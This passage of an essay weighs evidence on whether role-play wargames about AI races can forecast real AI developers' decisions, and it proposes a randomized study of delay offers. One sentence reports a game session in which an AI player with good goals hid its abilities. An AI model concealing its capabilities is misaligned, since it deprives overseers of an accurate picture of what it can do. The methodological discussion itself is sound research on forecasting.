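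Green admits other weaknesses. Eight conflicts are a small sample, and he may have picked unusual ones by choosing those with plenty of information. He wrote most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, when it is easier to include the right one. There is no sign that the game theorists built formal models, so he tested the experts rather than the theory. Seven correct out of eight is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47 to over 99 per cent (exact 95 per cent interval).

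The evidence for role-play as a forecasting method has some of the same weakness as the evidence from Intelligence Rising, because it also comes from a small circle of people. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment* (2002), J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not the Armstrong of the race model) argued that the biases in Green's first study favoured game theory, so the real advantage of role-play was probably larger. He was hardly a neutral judge, since four of the six conflicts, and much of the data on them, came from his own earlier research. Three years later, Green still could not find any comparison of this kind by anyone except himself and Armstrong.

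### From pay disputes to an AI race

Applying these results to AI games is risky. Green's participants received descriptions of real situations, and he had people who knew the situations check some of the descriptions. The designers of an AI game describe a situation that nobody has been in. Armstrong advises in *Role Playing* (2001) that a role-play should match the actual situation in key respects, but nobody can check that match for a company about to deploy RTAI.

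Green's role-players also made one decision in an hour or so, while players in an AI game make many in sequence. If a session depends on five decisions in a row, and each has a 62 per cent chance of matching reality, the whole sequence matches about 9 per cent of the time (0.62⁵). The end of a long game, when players decide whether to deploy, is therefore a much weaker forecast than any single choice in it.

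The method also seems to need an opponent. Green dropped one of his original conflicts, in which a drug company's board decided what to do about a harmful product, because neither consumers nor regulators took part in the role-play. RAND's exercises, where officials advise a president and nobody plays the company, have the same gap. Green's later results therefore support games with rival players, such as Intelligence Rising, more strongly than they support committee exercises.

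In *Role thinking*, Green and Armstrong (2009) found that people who thought their way into each party's position in nine conflicts predicted the decisions correctly 31 to 33 per cent of the time, barely better than chance at 28 per cent. Groups that acted out the roles were right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who writes a scenario alone, choosing every side's moves, is doing something close to role thinking. If these results carry over, a developer's decision in a well-run game deserves more weight than the same decision in a written story.

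An example shows how much the rules of a game can reduce that weight. Suppose that, before hearing of any games, someone thinks a real developer is equally likely to delay or deploy in a certain crisis. If a majority of role-plays pointed the wrong way only one time in eight, as in Green's study, then seeing most teams deploy should raise the probability of deployment from 50 to 88 per cent. Now suppose that the victory conditions push so hard towards deployment that most teams would deploy 95 per cent of the time if real developers would deploy, and 80 per cent of the time even if real developers would delay. The same result then raises the probability to only 54 per cent:

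0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 0.54

All of these inputs are invented or borrowed, but the gap between 88 and 54 per cent depends almost entirely on how players would act under rules that didn't reward deployment, which is unknown.

### What games can reveal without forecasting

Defenders of gaming often make a different claim, that games produce ideas. The economist Thomas Schelling, whom Green quotes, wrote in 1961 that "no straightforward analytical process" would produce a complete map of the routes and outcomes hidden in a conflict, but he thought role-plays do generate this kind of complexity, and fruitfully. The game theorist Martin Shubik valued seeing a conflict from the other side, and thought that playing a role foreign to one's own interests could give insights that are hard to get any other way.

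Green also describes a company that ignored what a game revealed and suffered for it. In 1999 New Zealand's government split up its electricity generator, and managers at the rival firm Contact Energy wanted to know how the new competitors would behave. Contact's executives played the competitors' managers in trading simulations, but the players' behaviour differed so much from what the executives thought sensible companies would do that they disregarded it. One of the managers later said that the exercise had "already foretold the future". This is a single case recounted afterwards by one participant, and companies that ignored a misleading exercise have no reason to report it. Even so, these players knew the industry and were still surprised by their own behaviour in the game.

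The AI games have produced misunderstandings that an analyst working alone might not have thought of. In the AI Futures session where an AI with good goals hid its abilities, the other players took it for an enemy, a mistake that an analyst who knew the AI's goals would have had no reason to make. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that players came away humbler about strategy, having watched other teams wreck their plans, and more aware of how much depends on computing power and security against hackers. The facilitators stress that these are impressions from talking to players, which a separate study will test with surveys and interviews.

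The facilitators changed their minds too. After years of running the game, they became more willing to accept China winning an AI race, as long as an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. They live in Britain and the United States and describe themselves as strongly committed to Western values, so they are unlikely to have built this conclusion into the game. The change may reflect a real insight, or it may come from spending almost 200 hours watching a story in which the alternative is often a catastrophe.

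Ideas from a game need less proof than forecasts because people can check them by other means. If a game suggests that thieves might steal a company's model just before deployment, security engineers can test the company's defences without knowing how often the theft happened in play. Most of the findings in the AI games are best used as ideas to check, including the one about delay, which gives a company good reason to ask who would have the authority to accept such an offer.

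Games can miss things too. The designers of Intelligence Rising had expected AI products to become hugely popular, but they did not specifically anticipate ChatGPT. They also say the game poorly simulates Sam Altman's growing influence and the rise of companies that give their models away. A list of dangers drawn from the games is therefore a starting point and may leave out important ones.

### A study that would deserve more weight

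Researchers in security studies have been moving towards wargames that work as experiments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite work by Reddie and co-authors on "next-generation" wargames. Schneider and colleagues ran a crisis game with 580 players, which shows that organisers can vary the conditions and still recruit enough people. An AI game could use the same approach to study delay.

The organisers would vary the payoffs and the facilitator. In half the sessions, a safe ending would count as a win for everybody, as in the replays suggested earlier. One of the designers would run half the sessions, and an outsider with a written script would run the rest. A computer would assign the conditions at random, and each facilitator would run sessions with both kinds of payoff, so that one person's habits couldn't be mistaken for an effect of the rules.

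The study would need about 49 sessions with each payoff to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in delays from 5 to 25 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Running 100 sessions, 25 for each combination, would cover both comparisons, provided that the effect of the payoffs doesn't depend much on who facilitates. Full sessions of four hours would take 400 hours, twice as long as the 43 games. If every group replayed one saved position for 45 minutes, the total would fall to 75 hours. The shorter version would lose the history between teams that may make some of them unwilling to trust a rival, so the organisers should run a few full sessions as a check.

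Before the first session, the researchers would publish their main question and their definition of a delay, including whether waiting one turn to get a better deal counts. They would promise to report every offer of a delay, even those in sessions that broke down. They would also ask supporters and critics of these games to predict the result, which would make it harder for anyone to call an awkward finding obvious afterwards.

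Staff from AI developers would fill the same share of the company seats in every condition. If they were all in the sessions with shared payoffs, nobody could tell whether the payoffs or the people had caused the delays. Some would refuse to be recorded. For their sessions, the organisers could publish a log of each offer, the team's answer and its stated reason, and for the rest, full transcripts without names. Two readers who didn't know the payoffs would then classify each decision separately, and the study would report how often they agreed.

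If delays stayed near zero when everybody could win, the victory conditions would no longer explain the original finding, which would then deserve more weight. If delays rose to 25 per cent or more, the rules would have produced much of the original result.

Neither result would show that players decide as real companies do. To test this, organisers would need decisions that real companies are about to make. Green recommended testing role-play on conflicts that are still unresolved, and AI developers are involved in plenty of them. Players could act out a company's decision on whether to release a model on the date it has announced, weaken a promise in its next safety framework, or publish an outside evaluator's criticism in full. The organisers would list the possible decisions in advance, run about ten role-plays of each case, as Green did for his three new conflicts, and collect ordinary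 forecasts from people who don't play. They would publish all the predictions before the company acted.

After 20 or 30 such cases, the games would have a track record. If the role-plays predicted decisions about next month's release no better than ordinary forecasts did, there would be little reason to trust them on the last decision before superintelligence. Even if they did much better, trusting them on that decision would mean extrapolating a long way, from choices that companies make every few months to one that nobody has made.
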